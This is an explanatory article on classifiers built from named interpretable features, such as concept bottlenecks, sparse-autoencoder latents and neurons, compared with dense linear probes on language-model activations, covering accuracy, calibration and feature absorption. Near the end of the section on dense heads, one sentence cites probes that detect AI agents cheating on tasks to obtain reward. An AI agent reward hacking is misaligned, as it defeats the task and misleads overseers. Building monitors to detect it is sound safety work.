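# Classifiers built from interpretable features compared with trained heads on dense representations: inspectability, accuracy and calibration

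## What are the two kinds of classifier, and what is traded between them?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, a mild or a severe case of arthritis, or one of two hundred bird species. Most classifiers for text and images now start from a neural network that already turns the raw input into a long list of numbers. The builder can feed the whole list to a small trained layer, called a "head", which learns any combination of the numbers that works. Alternatively, the builder can reduce the input to a handful of named quantities, such as "mentions a refund" or "has a hooked bill", and base the decision on those alone. People can read and correct a classifier built from named quantities, but one trained on the full list is usually more accurate, because the named quantities rarely cover everything in the input that bears on the answer.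 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, uses the usual name for this tension, the "accuracy-interpretability trade-off".

### One task done both ways

Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from its other customer messages, and its staff have already labelled a few thousand old messages. It runs each message through a language model, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a medium-sized model, each vector has about four thousand entries. To get one vector for the whole message, the company can keep the last token's vector or pool the vectors of all the tokens, which means combining them, for instance by taking the largest value in each position.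 The result is called a dense representation because almost every entry is non-zero for almost every message. Single entries usually have no agreed name.

A classifier trained on the whole of this vector is a dense head. The common choice is logistic regression, which computes a score s and turns it into a probability p:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the entries of the vector, each w is a weight learned in training, b is the constant intercept, and p is the estimated probability that the message is a complaint. Because s is a weighted sum, researchers also call this kind of dense head a linear probe.

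A feature classifier can use the same formula with different inputs. Suppose the company chooses k = 3 named features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent: "mentions a charge or refund", "reports that something does not work" and "thanks the staff". Training produces the weights 1.8, 2.2 and −1.5, with an intercept of −1.6 (all invented numbers). The classifier then gives the following results for three messages.

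| Message | Charge or refund | Does not work | Thanks | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged me twice and the app still crashes." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| "Thanks for sorting out my refund!" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| "Third week running that you'll call me tomorrow." | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.17 |

Each weight can be interpreted directly. A report that something does not work adds 2.2 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a complaint by e^2.2, or about nine. The formula misses the third message, which is plainly a complaint, because none of the three features is present and the score is just the intercept. Anyone can see this and add a fourth feature for broken promises. A dense head may well catch the same message without an added feature, because activations also carry traces of tone and circumstance that nobody thought to list. But when a dense head misses a complaint,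 nobody can find a comparable explanation by reading its four thousand unnamed weights.

Four thousand weights are also enough to fit accidents of the training messages, such as the phrasing of one unusually angry customer. The standard remedy is regularisation, which means training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. L2 regularisation adds λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and L1 regularisation adds λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where λ sets the strength. The L2 penalty pushes a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it leaves nearly all weights small but non-zero. The L1 penalty pushes with the same strength at any size, so a weight that reduces the prediction error too little to offset its penalty ends at exactly zero, and its input drops out of the formula. L1 therefore also selects features. Following this logic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary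 Learning Features as Classifiers*, used L1 for the classifier on named features and L2 for the one on raw activations when they built detectors for prompts about biological weapons at the AI company Anthropic.

To choose λ, builders usually split the labelled data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing λ and any other settings, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. The features should also be chosen on the validation set. If a company tries fifty sets of features and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new data.

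### Where the named features come from

The oldest source of interpretable features is human labelling. People choose a list of concepts, annotate examples, and train a small classifier for each concept. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, did this for 65 traits of face images, such as "bald" and "soft lighting". They sent each job to three online workers and kept only the labels all three agreed on, which gave them more than 125,000 labels in a month for under $5,000. Labels that only a radiologist can supply would cost far more.

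A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes this arrangement strict. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a function f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to a set of concept scores and f makes the final prediction from those scores alone. In their knee X-ray model, g predicts ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and f predicts the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that score, and the prediction changes accordingly. Overwriting a score would not change the prediction in a model that predicts the concepts alongside the severity, because the severity is not computed from the concept scores.

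The builder can also get a concept list by asking a language model which properties distinguish complaints from other messages. A model then scores every message for each property, which removes most of the labelling. However, the scoring model may not apply a phrase such as "expresses frustration" the way a reader of the formula would.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) draws features out of the dense representation itself, without a list of concepts. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes

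z = ReLU(Wh + c)

and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = Dz + a

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the matrices W and D and the vectors a and c. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent contributes. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over activations from a large body of text. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty again, this time on the latents instead of on a classifier's weights, and it keeps most latents at zero for any given token. Barez and colleagues point out a loophole: the network could shrink every latent and lengthen the columns of D to compensate, which lowers the penalty with no gain in sparsity. Designers usually close it by fixing the length of each column at one.

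The dictionary is typically several times larger than the activation vector, and can be much larger. One SAE that Bricken and colleagues used, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had a million latents. Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers infer a description of each one from the passages on which it is most active, usually by having a language model read them.

The last source is the network's own neurons. A neuron in a language model is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. Its activation is a single number per token, so using it as a feature requires neither labels nor a dictionary. For years researchers mostly avoided neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated. This problem is much of the reason SAEs became popular. Two groups returned to neurons in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026),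 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have either a single function or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These detectors usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

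Interest in named features predates language models and has risen and fallen over time. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 kinds of animal to recognise classes for which they had no training images. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues used face attributes to cut the error of the best existing method on a standard benchmark by about 24%, so named features were then the more accurate choice. They remarked that many visual cues to a person's identity have no concise description, and added "simile" classifiers that measure how closely, say, a mouth resembles that of a particular reference person. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook these early systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the approach in 2020 by turning such networks into bottleneck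 models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced SAE latents in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracting a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model. An overlapping team at Anthropic tried them as classifier inputs in 2024, and *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) extended the idea to tasks such as detecting toxic text.

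### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 5 in 100 messages are complaints, a classifier that never predicts a complaint is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of complaints the classifier flags and the share of other messages it does not flag, so the same classifier scores 50%. F1 measures how well the classifier identifies complaints. It combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are complaints) with recall (the share of complaints that are flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

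All of these depend on a threshold, the probability above which the company treats a message as a complaint. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen complaint scores higher than a randomly chosen message of the other kind. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three complaints score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two other messages score 0.6 and 0.1. The complaint scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a complaint and another message, all except 0.3 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 0.6, balanced accuracy is 0.58 and F1 is 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases accuracy to 0.8 but doesn't change the AUC.

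AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would not change it either, but it would make the probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a company automatically answers every message that scores above 0.8 and sends those in the doubtful middle to a person. It needs the classifier to be right about 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.8. This property is called calibration, and a classifier can rank messages very well without it.

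### What is traded

The accuracy lost by relying on named concepts varies from task to task. On knee X-rays, the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had slightly smaller errors than a standard network (a root mean square error of 0.418 for the best of them, against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network got 17.5% wrong, while a bottleneck model that learned its 112 concepts first and the species afterwards got 24.3% wrong. Training both stages together reduced this to 19.9%, but joint training also lets the concept scores shift towards whatever helps the final prediction. This can cause leakage, where the scores carry information about the class that is not part of the concepts' stated meanings.

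Transparency is harder to define, because the word covers two properties, and a classifier can have one without the other. It can mean that the formula is short enough for a person to read through, or that the features match their names. The face verifier of Kumar and colleagues had well-named inputs but passed them to a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, which can't be read as a list of weights. The knee model likewise puts a small neural network on top of its ten concepts. The bird model uses a linear layer, but with 112 concepts and 200 species it has 22,400 weights, too many for a person to read through.

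The reverse case, a short formula over misnamed features, is more misleading because it looks transparent. *DUNE* (2026), a study of how to split polysemantic neurons into cleaner units, lists a neuron with the automatic description "mathematical limits and infinity". It fires on a formula containing a limit, but also on the name of a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and on a sentence about the federal no-fly list. A complaint classifier that used this neuron as an input could have only three terms and still give its reader a false explanation. *Clarity* (2026) makes the general point that a concept bottleneck model can have near-perfect accuracy and a very sparse formula even when none of the concepts it relies on are correct.

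When people supplied the concept labels, the builder can check the names by comparing predicted concepts with true ones on held-out data. SAE latents and neurons have no such labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis, to be tested by whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. They regard success on near misses, texts that resemble the described property without having it, as stronger evidence than success on ordinary negatives. In the best-known recent result, Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This is encouraging, but the negative passages were random text, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on near misses.

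## How is a classifier built from a few named features?

The builder of a feature classifier first picks a layer of the network and a source of features, then computes the features for every labelled example and pools them into one value per feature. Next, the builder selects k features, checks their names and fits the weights. The builder repeats the selection and fitting for several values of k to see which does best on validation data.

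### From messages to a table of numbers

Any layer of a language model can supply the features, but builders usually choose a middle layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on small sets of neurons in seven language models. They found many neurons in early layers that respond to particular words and phrases, and neurons in middle layers that seem dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* compared an early, a middle and a late layer in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the middle layer usually scored slightly higher. The advantage is small, so a builder should still try a few layers on the validation set.

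Few builders need to train a sparse autoencoder themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, hosts ready-made ones with descriptions of their latents, including the Gemma Scope 2 set that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 3 models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders for a Gemma 2 model on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They found that the total number of latents mattered little, but autoencoders with more latents active per token gave better classifiers. A specialised subject can justify training a new autoencoder: Bricken and colleagues improved their detectors on all test sets but one by adding biology text to the autoencoder's training data. They also found that if the language model learned from text with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, the autoencoder's training text and the classifier's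 examples need those markers too.

The builder then pools each latent's values over the tokens. Suppose a latent for refunds is active on only two tokens of a forty-token message, with values 6 and 9. Pooling by the maximum gives 9, by the sum 15 and by the mean about 0.4. Keeping only the last token's value gives 0 unless the latent is active there. The sum tends to grow with the length of the message, and the mean dilutes a single mention in a long one. The maximum avoids both problems, but a longer text gives every latent more chances to be active at least once. Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling produced about a hundred times as many active features per prompt as using the last token, which they thought might lead to overfitting.

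Many builders then binarise the pooled values, which means replacing each one with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and with 0 otherwise. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* uses the rule

F_bin[i] = 1 if F[i] > 1, otherwise 0

where F[i] is the sum of latent i over all tokens. A raw sum of 15 has no natural unit, so a weight on it is hard to interpret. A weight on a binary feature is simply the amount that the feature's presence adds to the score. Binarised features also take less memory. The cost is that one passing mention of a refund counts as much as ten furious demands. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising did not significantly help performance, so the case for it rests mainly on readability. Even then, it does not make a formula short. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* gave its classifiers the full set of binarised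 latents, up to 131,000 of them, and nobody could read a formula of that length.

Builders of image classifiers often start with names and construct features to match. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They deleted concepts longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts that did not seem to occur in the training images. They also deleted concepts too similar to a class name, because the feature "lemon" would not help explain why an image was classified as "lemon". To avoid labelling images by hand, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For each concept, they trained a weighted sum of the network's activations to rise and fall with CLIP's score. They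 then dropped every concept whose weighted sum had a similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 on validation images, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Selecting k features

A dictionary of 16,000 latents contains nearly 700 billion different sets of three, so builders rarely search for the best set directly. The simplest shortcut is to score each feature separately and keep the k highest. Kantamneni and colleagues use the mean-difference rule, which in the case of complaints gives feature i the score

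dᵢ = | average of zᵢ over complaints − average of zᵢ over other messages |

where zᵢ is the feature's value for a message. For a binary feature, this is the gap between two percentages. The rule needs only two averages per feature, so it works even with a million latents, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend it when speed matters most. Its weakness is that it depends on units. A latent with large activations can outrank a more reliable one with small activations, unless the builder rescales or binarises them first.

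Mutual information does not depend on units. It measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the class, in bits:

I(z; y) = Σ p(z, y) log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of feature value z and class y. Suppose half of all messages are complaints. An angry tone occurs in 60% of complaints and 30% of other messages, while a threat to cancel occurs in 25% of complaints and in no other message. The angry tone has the larger mean difference, 0.30 compared with 0.25, but the threat has the higher mutual information, 0.14 bits compared with 0.07, because every message that contains a threat is a complaint. For features that are not binary, the builder has to estimate the probabilities, for instance by sorting the values into bins, and the choice of bins can change the ranking.

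Because both rules look at one feature at a time, they can fill several of the k places with near-copies, such as "mentions a refund" and "asks for money back". Fitting all the features together under an L1 penalty largely avoids this, since the second of two near-copies reduces the prediction error too little to offset its penalty. The elastic net adds some L2 penalty to the L1:

minimise Σⱼ loss(yⱼ, pⱼ) + λ [ α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + (1 − α) ½ Σᵢ wᵢ² ]

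Here loss(yⱼ, pⱼ) is the prediction error on example j, and α is the share of L1 in the penalty. The L2 part matters when features overlap. If two features are identical, the L1 penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 2 or both have a weight of 1, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The squared weights in the L2 part add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the elastic net keeps both features. The selection then varies less between training samples, but the classifier uses more features. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, which is nearly pure L1, and chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

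*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) compared these options in a small logistic classifier for language-model agents. Three features picked by mutual information did about as well as L1 on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA (a success rate of 95.0% against 94.8%) and on the planning benchmark Plancraft (26.3% against 27.2%). L1 did better on WebShop, a simulated online shop (42.7% against 38.5%), but this is weak evidence because the standard deviation was 8.2 points. The elastic net stayed within one point of L1 in every environment and used one to five more features. A clearer argument for L1 is that it is convenient, since it has one setting, which cross-validation can choose, while ranking by mutual information needed a new k for each environment.

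Gurnee and colleagues add two slower methods. Adaptive thresholding fits a classifier to many features, keeps the k with the largest weights, refits, and repeats with a smaller k each time. This is useful for comparing many values of k. Optimal sparse probing finds the provably best set of k features, but it is only practical when k is small.

A person or a language model can also choose features by reading their descriptions. To detect the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance. It ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. A statistical rule cannot make this judgement because it cannot distinguish an accidental correlation in the training data from a meaningful one. Choosing features by description also works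 without labels. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and what they add to the model's output. But a reader who trusts a wrong description will choose the wrong feature, and a reader may also reject a useful feature whose relevance is not obvious.

When feature selection does use labels, the negative examples matter as much as the selection rule. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negatives are random words, the search may return a neuron for people in general, because few random words refer to people. Similarly, if the company's non-complaints are all thank-you notes, the selected features will separate rude messages from polite ones, and a neutral question about opening hours could be classified either way.

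### How features get their descriptions

If the builder selects features statistically, only the k selected features need descriptions. A builder who selects features by reading their descriptions needs one for every candidate beforehand, which is practical only because language models can write them. The usual method is to run the network over a large body of text, record where each feature is most active, and show those passages to a language model, which writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. One description method on Neuronpedia shows the model 24 tokens around each activation peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

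This method has known weaknesses. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that when a feature has several meanings, a single description tends to be vague and fit none of them well. A description based only on what activates a feature can also miss what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description does not mention John. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons to describe them, rather than only read passages.

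A feature can classify accurately even when its description is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". So the builder has to check each description separately. A good start is to read a few dozen of the company's own messages in which the feature is active and a few dozen in which it is not.

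### Fitting the weights and choosing k

Once the k features are chosen, the builder fits a logistic regression to those features alone. Gurnee and colleagues refit this way whichever selection rule they use. L1 selection gives a particular reason to refit, because the penalty that removes the other features also shrinks the weights of those that remain.

To choose k, the builder repeats the selection and fitting for values such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and compares the scores on the validation set. A large k often scores highest, so a builder who wants a readable formula may prefer the smallest k that scores nearly as well. Kantamneni and colleagues reported two sizes for this reason, 16 for readability and 128 for performance. On some tasks, no small k works well. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' classifiers for telling false statements from true ones kept improving until k reached about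 1,024.

### Reading the result

Suppose the company ends up with three binary features: "mentions a refund" with a weight of 2.0, "angry tone" with 1.5 and "thanks the staff" with −2.5. The intercept is −1.0. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the message is a complaint.

| Features present | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, angry | −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
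| Refund, angry, thanks | −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Refund only | −1.0 + 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Refund, thanks | −1.0 + 2.0 − 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Each feature's contribution is its weight times its value, and the log-odds are the sum of these contributions and the intercept. In the message with all three features, the contribution of "thanks the staff" cancels the rest of the sum, so the probability is 0.5. If the company thinks politeness shouldn't lower a complaint's score, it can delete that feature, and the same message then scores 0.92.

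Contributions add in log-odds, not in probability. Deleting "angry tone" always subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of an angry message, which lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.73 for the message in the first row and from 0.50 to 0.18 for the one with all three features. Deleting a feature also leaves the other weights unchanged, although the company fitted them with that feature present. Bricken and colleagues instead retrained the classifier after removing a feature, which lets the remaining weights adjust. If angry messages often mention refunds, retraining without "angry tone" would probably raise the weight on refunds.

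When features are not binary, the weights alone can mislead about which features contribute most to a score or to a change in it. A latent with a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 12 contributes 3.6, more than one with a weight of 2.0 and an activation of 1. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested two classifiers that detect harmful prompts. They rephrased or reformatted each prompt and split the resulting change in score into one term per latent, the weight times the change in activation. The latents whose activations changed strongly and consistently contributed about twice as much, on average, as the latents with the largest weights.

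### Trees and scoring sheets

The weighted sum is the most common final form, but the same features can go into a decision tree, which checks one yes-or-no condition at a time. For the complaint example, a tree could first check whether the message thanks the staff, and if so classify it as no complaint. Otherwise it would check the refund feature and then the tone feature, and classify the message as a complaint if either is present. People can follow such a tree without arithmetic. A tree can also make one feature count only when another is present, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. However, all messages that end at the same branch get the same probability, and a tree with enough branches to be accurate soon becomes hard to read. Bricken and colleagues drew a tree to detect prompts about biological weapons using three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, how to turn something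 into an aerosol, and how to keep a pathogen viable. Even their deeper trees, with up to five checks in a row, performed worse than logistic regression.

A scoring sheet is a weighted sum with whole-number points, so that people can add it up by hand. The Apgar score, for example, gives newborn babies 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs. To make a sheet from fitted weights, the builder divides them by a common unit and rounds the results. With a unit of 0.5, the complaint classifier becomes 4 points for a refund, 3 for an angry tone and −5 for thanks, and a message is a likely complaint if it scores more than 2. No rounding is needed here, so the sheet is equivalent to the original formula. With a unit of 1, the points become 2, 2 and −3. This rounding doesn't change the decision at the 0.5 threshold for any of the eight possible combinations of features, but it can harm calibration because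 it changes some probabilities. A message with only an angry tone, for instance, goes from 0.62 to 0.73.

### The procedure for a dense head

A dense head takes far fewer steps to build because the builder doesn't have to select or describe features or choose k. The builder fits an L2-penalised logistic regression to the last token's vector and uses the validation set to choose λ and the layer.

The main refinement concerns pooling. Taking the largest value in each position suits latents, but it worked poorly for dense vectors when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it, probably because single positions have no meaning of their own. They trained a head that learns which tokens to use:

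s = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ · q)

Here xₜ is the vector at token t, and training sets the vectors q and v. The product of xₜ and q determines how much token t counts, and the product of xₜ and v is that token's evidence for the class. Companies use dense heads for demanding work. For example, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is cheating on its task to obtain a reward.

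## What flexibility does the restriction to named features remove?

The flexibility of a classifier is the range of decision rules it can express. (*Clarity* uses the word differently, for a model's ability to gain accuracy by departing from the meanings of its concepts.) When the features are weighted sums of the activations, simple algebra shows exactly what the restriction removes. The effect is less clear in other cases, and sometimes a feature classifier can express rules that a linear dense head cannot.

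### Why k linear features allow only k directions

Suppose every feature is a weighted sum of the activations, as concept scores in image classifiers often are. If the activation vector h has d entries, the k scores are c = Ah, where A is a table of weights with k rows and d columns. A linear classifier on the scores computes

s = b + wᵀc = b + wᵀAh = b + (Aᵀw)ᵀh

The last expression is the formula of a dense head with weight vector Aᵀw, so every such feature classifier is also a dense head. The reverse is not true, because Aᵀw is a sum of the k rows of A, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of w, and most weight vectors cannot be written this way.

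For example, a classifier might use two features, c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₃, computed from three activations. Weights w₁ and w₂ on the features are equivalent to dense weights (w₁, w₁, w₂). If complaints differ from other messages only in h₁ − h₂, separating them requires dense weights proportional to (1, −1, 0), which no choice of w₁ and w₂ produces.

The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has 3,584 activations per token. A classifier on 16 linear features can use only 16 directions in that space, so it gives the same probability to any two messages that differ only along the remaining 3,568. Sixteen directions picked at random would capture on average 16/3,584 of the squared length of any given dense head's weights, or less than half a percent. Builders capture much more than this by choosing relevant features.

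The dense heads include all these feature classifiers, so the best-fitting dense head fits the training data at least as well as any of them, though it may do worse on new data.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how the restriction loosens as k grows. They drew the rows of A at random, so the "concepts" had no meaning at all, and asked how closely a linear classifier on k of them could imitate a given dense head with weights u. The average squared error E(k) satisfies

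E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖u‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the variance of the representation in its most variable direction. For d = 3,584, the factor in brackets is 0.996 with 16 concepts, 0.5 with 1,792 and zero with 3,584. The zero is easy to verify. When A has d independent rows it has an inverse, so the weights w = (Aᵀ)⁻¹u reproduce the dense head exactly, whatever names the builder gives the rows.

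The restriction can disappear with far fewer than d concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if all activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. Activations tend to lie close to surfaces of far fewer than d dimensions, so m may be modest. In an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), classifiers used the predicted probabilities of random yes-or-no concepts. As the number of concepts grew, the classifiers approached the performance of a model with access to all the features. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 let less information through, but still more than intended. Image classifiers can do well with random words as concepts for the same reason. A bottleneck with thousands of concepts may therefore barely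 restrict the classifier.

### When a feature classifier can do more than a linear head

The derivation does not cover non-linear features. An SAE latent stays at zero up to a threshold and rises after it, which can help a classifier separate messages that a linear head cannot. Suppose one direction in the activations represents temperature, with a value of +1 for "my room was too hot", −1 for "my room was too cold" and 0 for a message about something else. A linear head on this direction scores the neutral message halfway between the other two, so it cannot flag both complaints without also flagging the neutral message. A classifier with one latent for "too hot" and another for "too cold" can flag only the complaints by using a positive weight on each latent and a negative intercept.

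Max pooling is also non-linear. A refund latent's maximum over all tokens records whether a refund came up anywhere in the message, while a head on the last token's vector can detect this only if the network has carried the information to that token. A dense head can make up for both disadvantages if the builder adds attention pooling and replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. A feature classifier may therefore beat a dense head only because the head lacked these additions.

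Fewer weights can also help when labels are scarce. With 50 labelled messages and 3,584 activations, a linear head can almost always fit all 50 labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled. A classifier with 16 fixed features rarely can, so a good fit is stronger evidence of a real pattern. But regularisation gives a dense head some of the same protection against overfitting. A builder who uses the same 50 messages to pick 16 latents out of 16,000 can also easily pick some that match the labels only by chance. The advantage is most reliable when the features are chosen before anyone looks at the labels.

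### What a named list leaves out

A classifier restricted to named features most obviously loses signals that nobody named, such as the broken promise that the first complaint formula missed. With an SAE, it can also lose a signal because the dictionary failed to reconstruct it. The activation vector is the sum of the reconstruction and an error, h = ĥ + e, and a classifier on latents has no access to e. Suppose the direction for "threatens to contact the regulator" accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that reconstructs 99% of the variance could miss this direction entirely, even though it may be the best single sign of a serious complaint. Researchers can look for such losses by training a classifier on e alone.

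A weighted sum also cannot express some interactions between features. Consider messages about orders that are past their delivery date, with the features "has arrived" and "customer cancelled". Something is wrong if a cancelled order arrived anyway, or if an order is neither cancelled nor delivered. With bias b and feature weights w₁ and w₂, these two problem cases score b + w₁ + w₂ and b, while the two harmless cases score b + w₁ and b + w₂. Both pairs add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so the problem cases cannot both score above zero while the harmless ones both score below it. A linear dense head has the same limit, but the network may already have combined the two facts into a direction for "something went wrong with this order", which the head can use.

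Other properties do not fit well into a single yes-or-no feature. "Complains of a late delivery" applies equally whether the parcel is one day late or three weeks late. Some properties need more than one number. If a network places the days of the week around a circle, a classifier needs two coordinates to locate a day, and a latent for "Friday" gives only a rough idea of how close Thursday is. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries built from whole subspaces or curved surfaces to capture this structure, but such units are harder to describe in a phrase.

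Named features also make it harder to switch tasks. If the company later wants to sort messages by urgency, it can fit a new dense head to its stored vectors. The features "mentions a refund", "angry tone" and "thanks the staff" contain little information about urgency, so the feature classifier needs new ones. Adding them takes a lot of work if concepts are labelled by hand, but fairly little with a large SAE dictionary, provided it has suitable latents.

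### Splitting and absorption

Even when a dictionary has a latent for the right property, the latent may cover only part of it. One reason is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides a concept among several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for a small Gemma 2 model had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier for the letter needs both, which uses two of its k places. Splitting does little harm to readability because each latent is easy to recognise.

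Feature absorption is harder to notice. The same researchers found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short". There, a different latent that responds to variants of the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the letter.

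The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. If the SAE represents the token with one latent for each, both have the value 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing diagonally between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the diagonal latent, and the general "starts with S" latent stays off when the token is "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower one was present.

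"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption, in which a latent fails to activate on some inputs that have its property because a more specific latent activates instead. It occurred in every language-model SAE tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the F1 of a linear probe. For a feature classifier, this means that an inactive latent is weak evidence that the property is absent. A latent for "mentions a refund" could fail to activate on every message containing "chargeback", and the classifier would treat those messages as if they had nothing to do with money. A reader who checks only the messages where the latent is active will not see the ones it missed.

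### Rudin's argument against a general trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a "myth" that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

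In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model on a credit-scoring dataset with 23 columns about people's credit histories. An interpretable additive model had the highest AUC, 0.806, followed by logistic regression with 0.801. An eight-layer neural network reached 0.792. A decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, roughly as accurate as the neural network and boosted trees.

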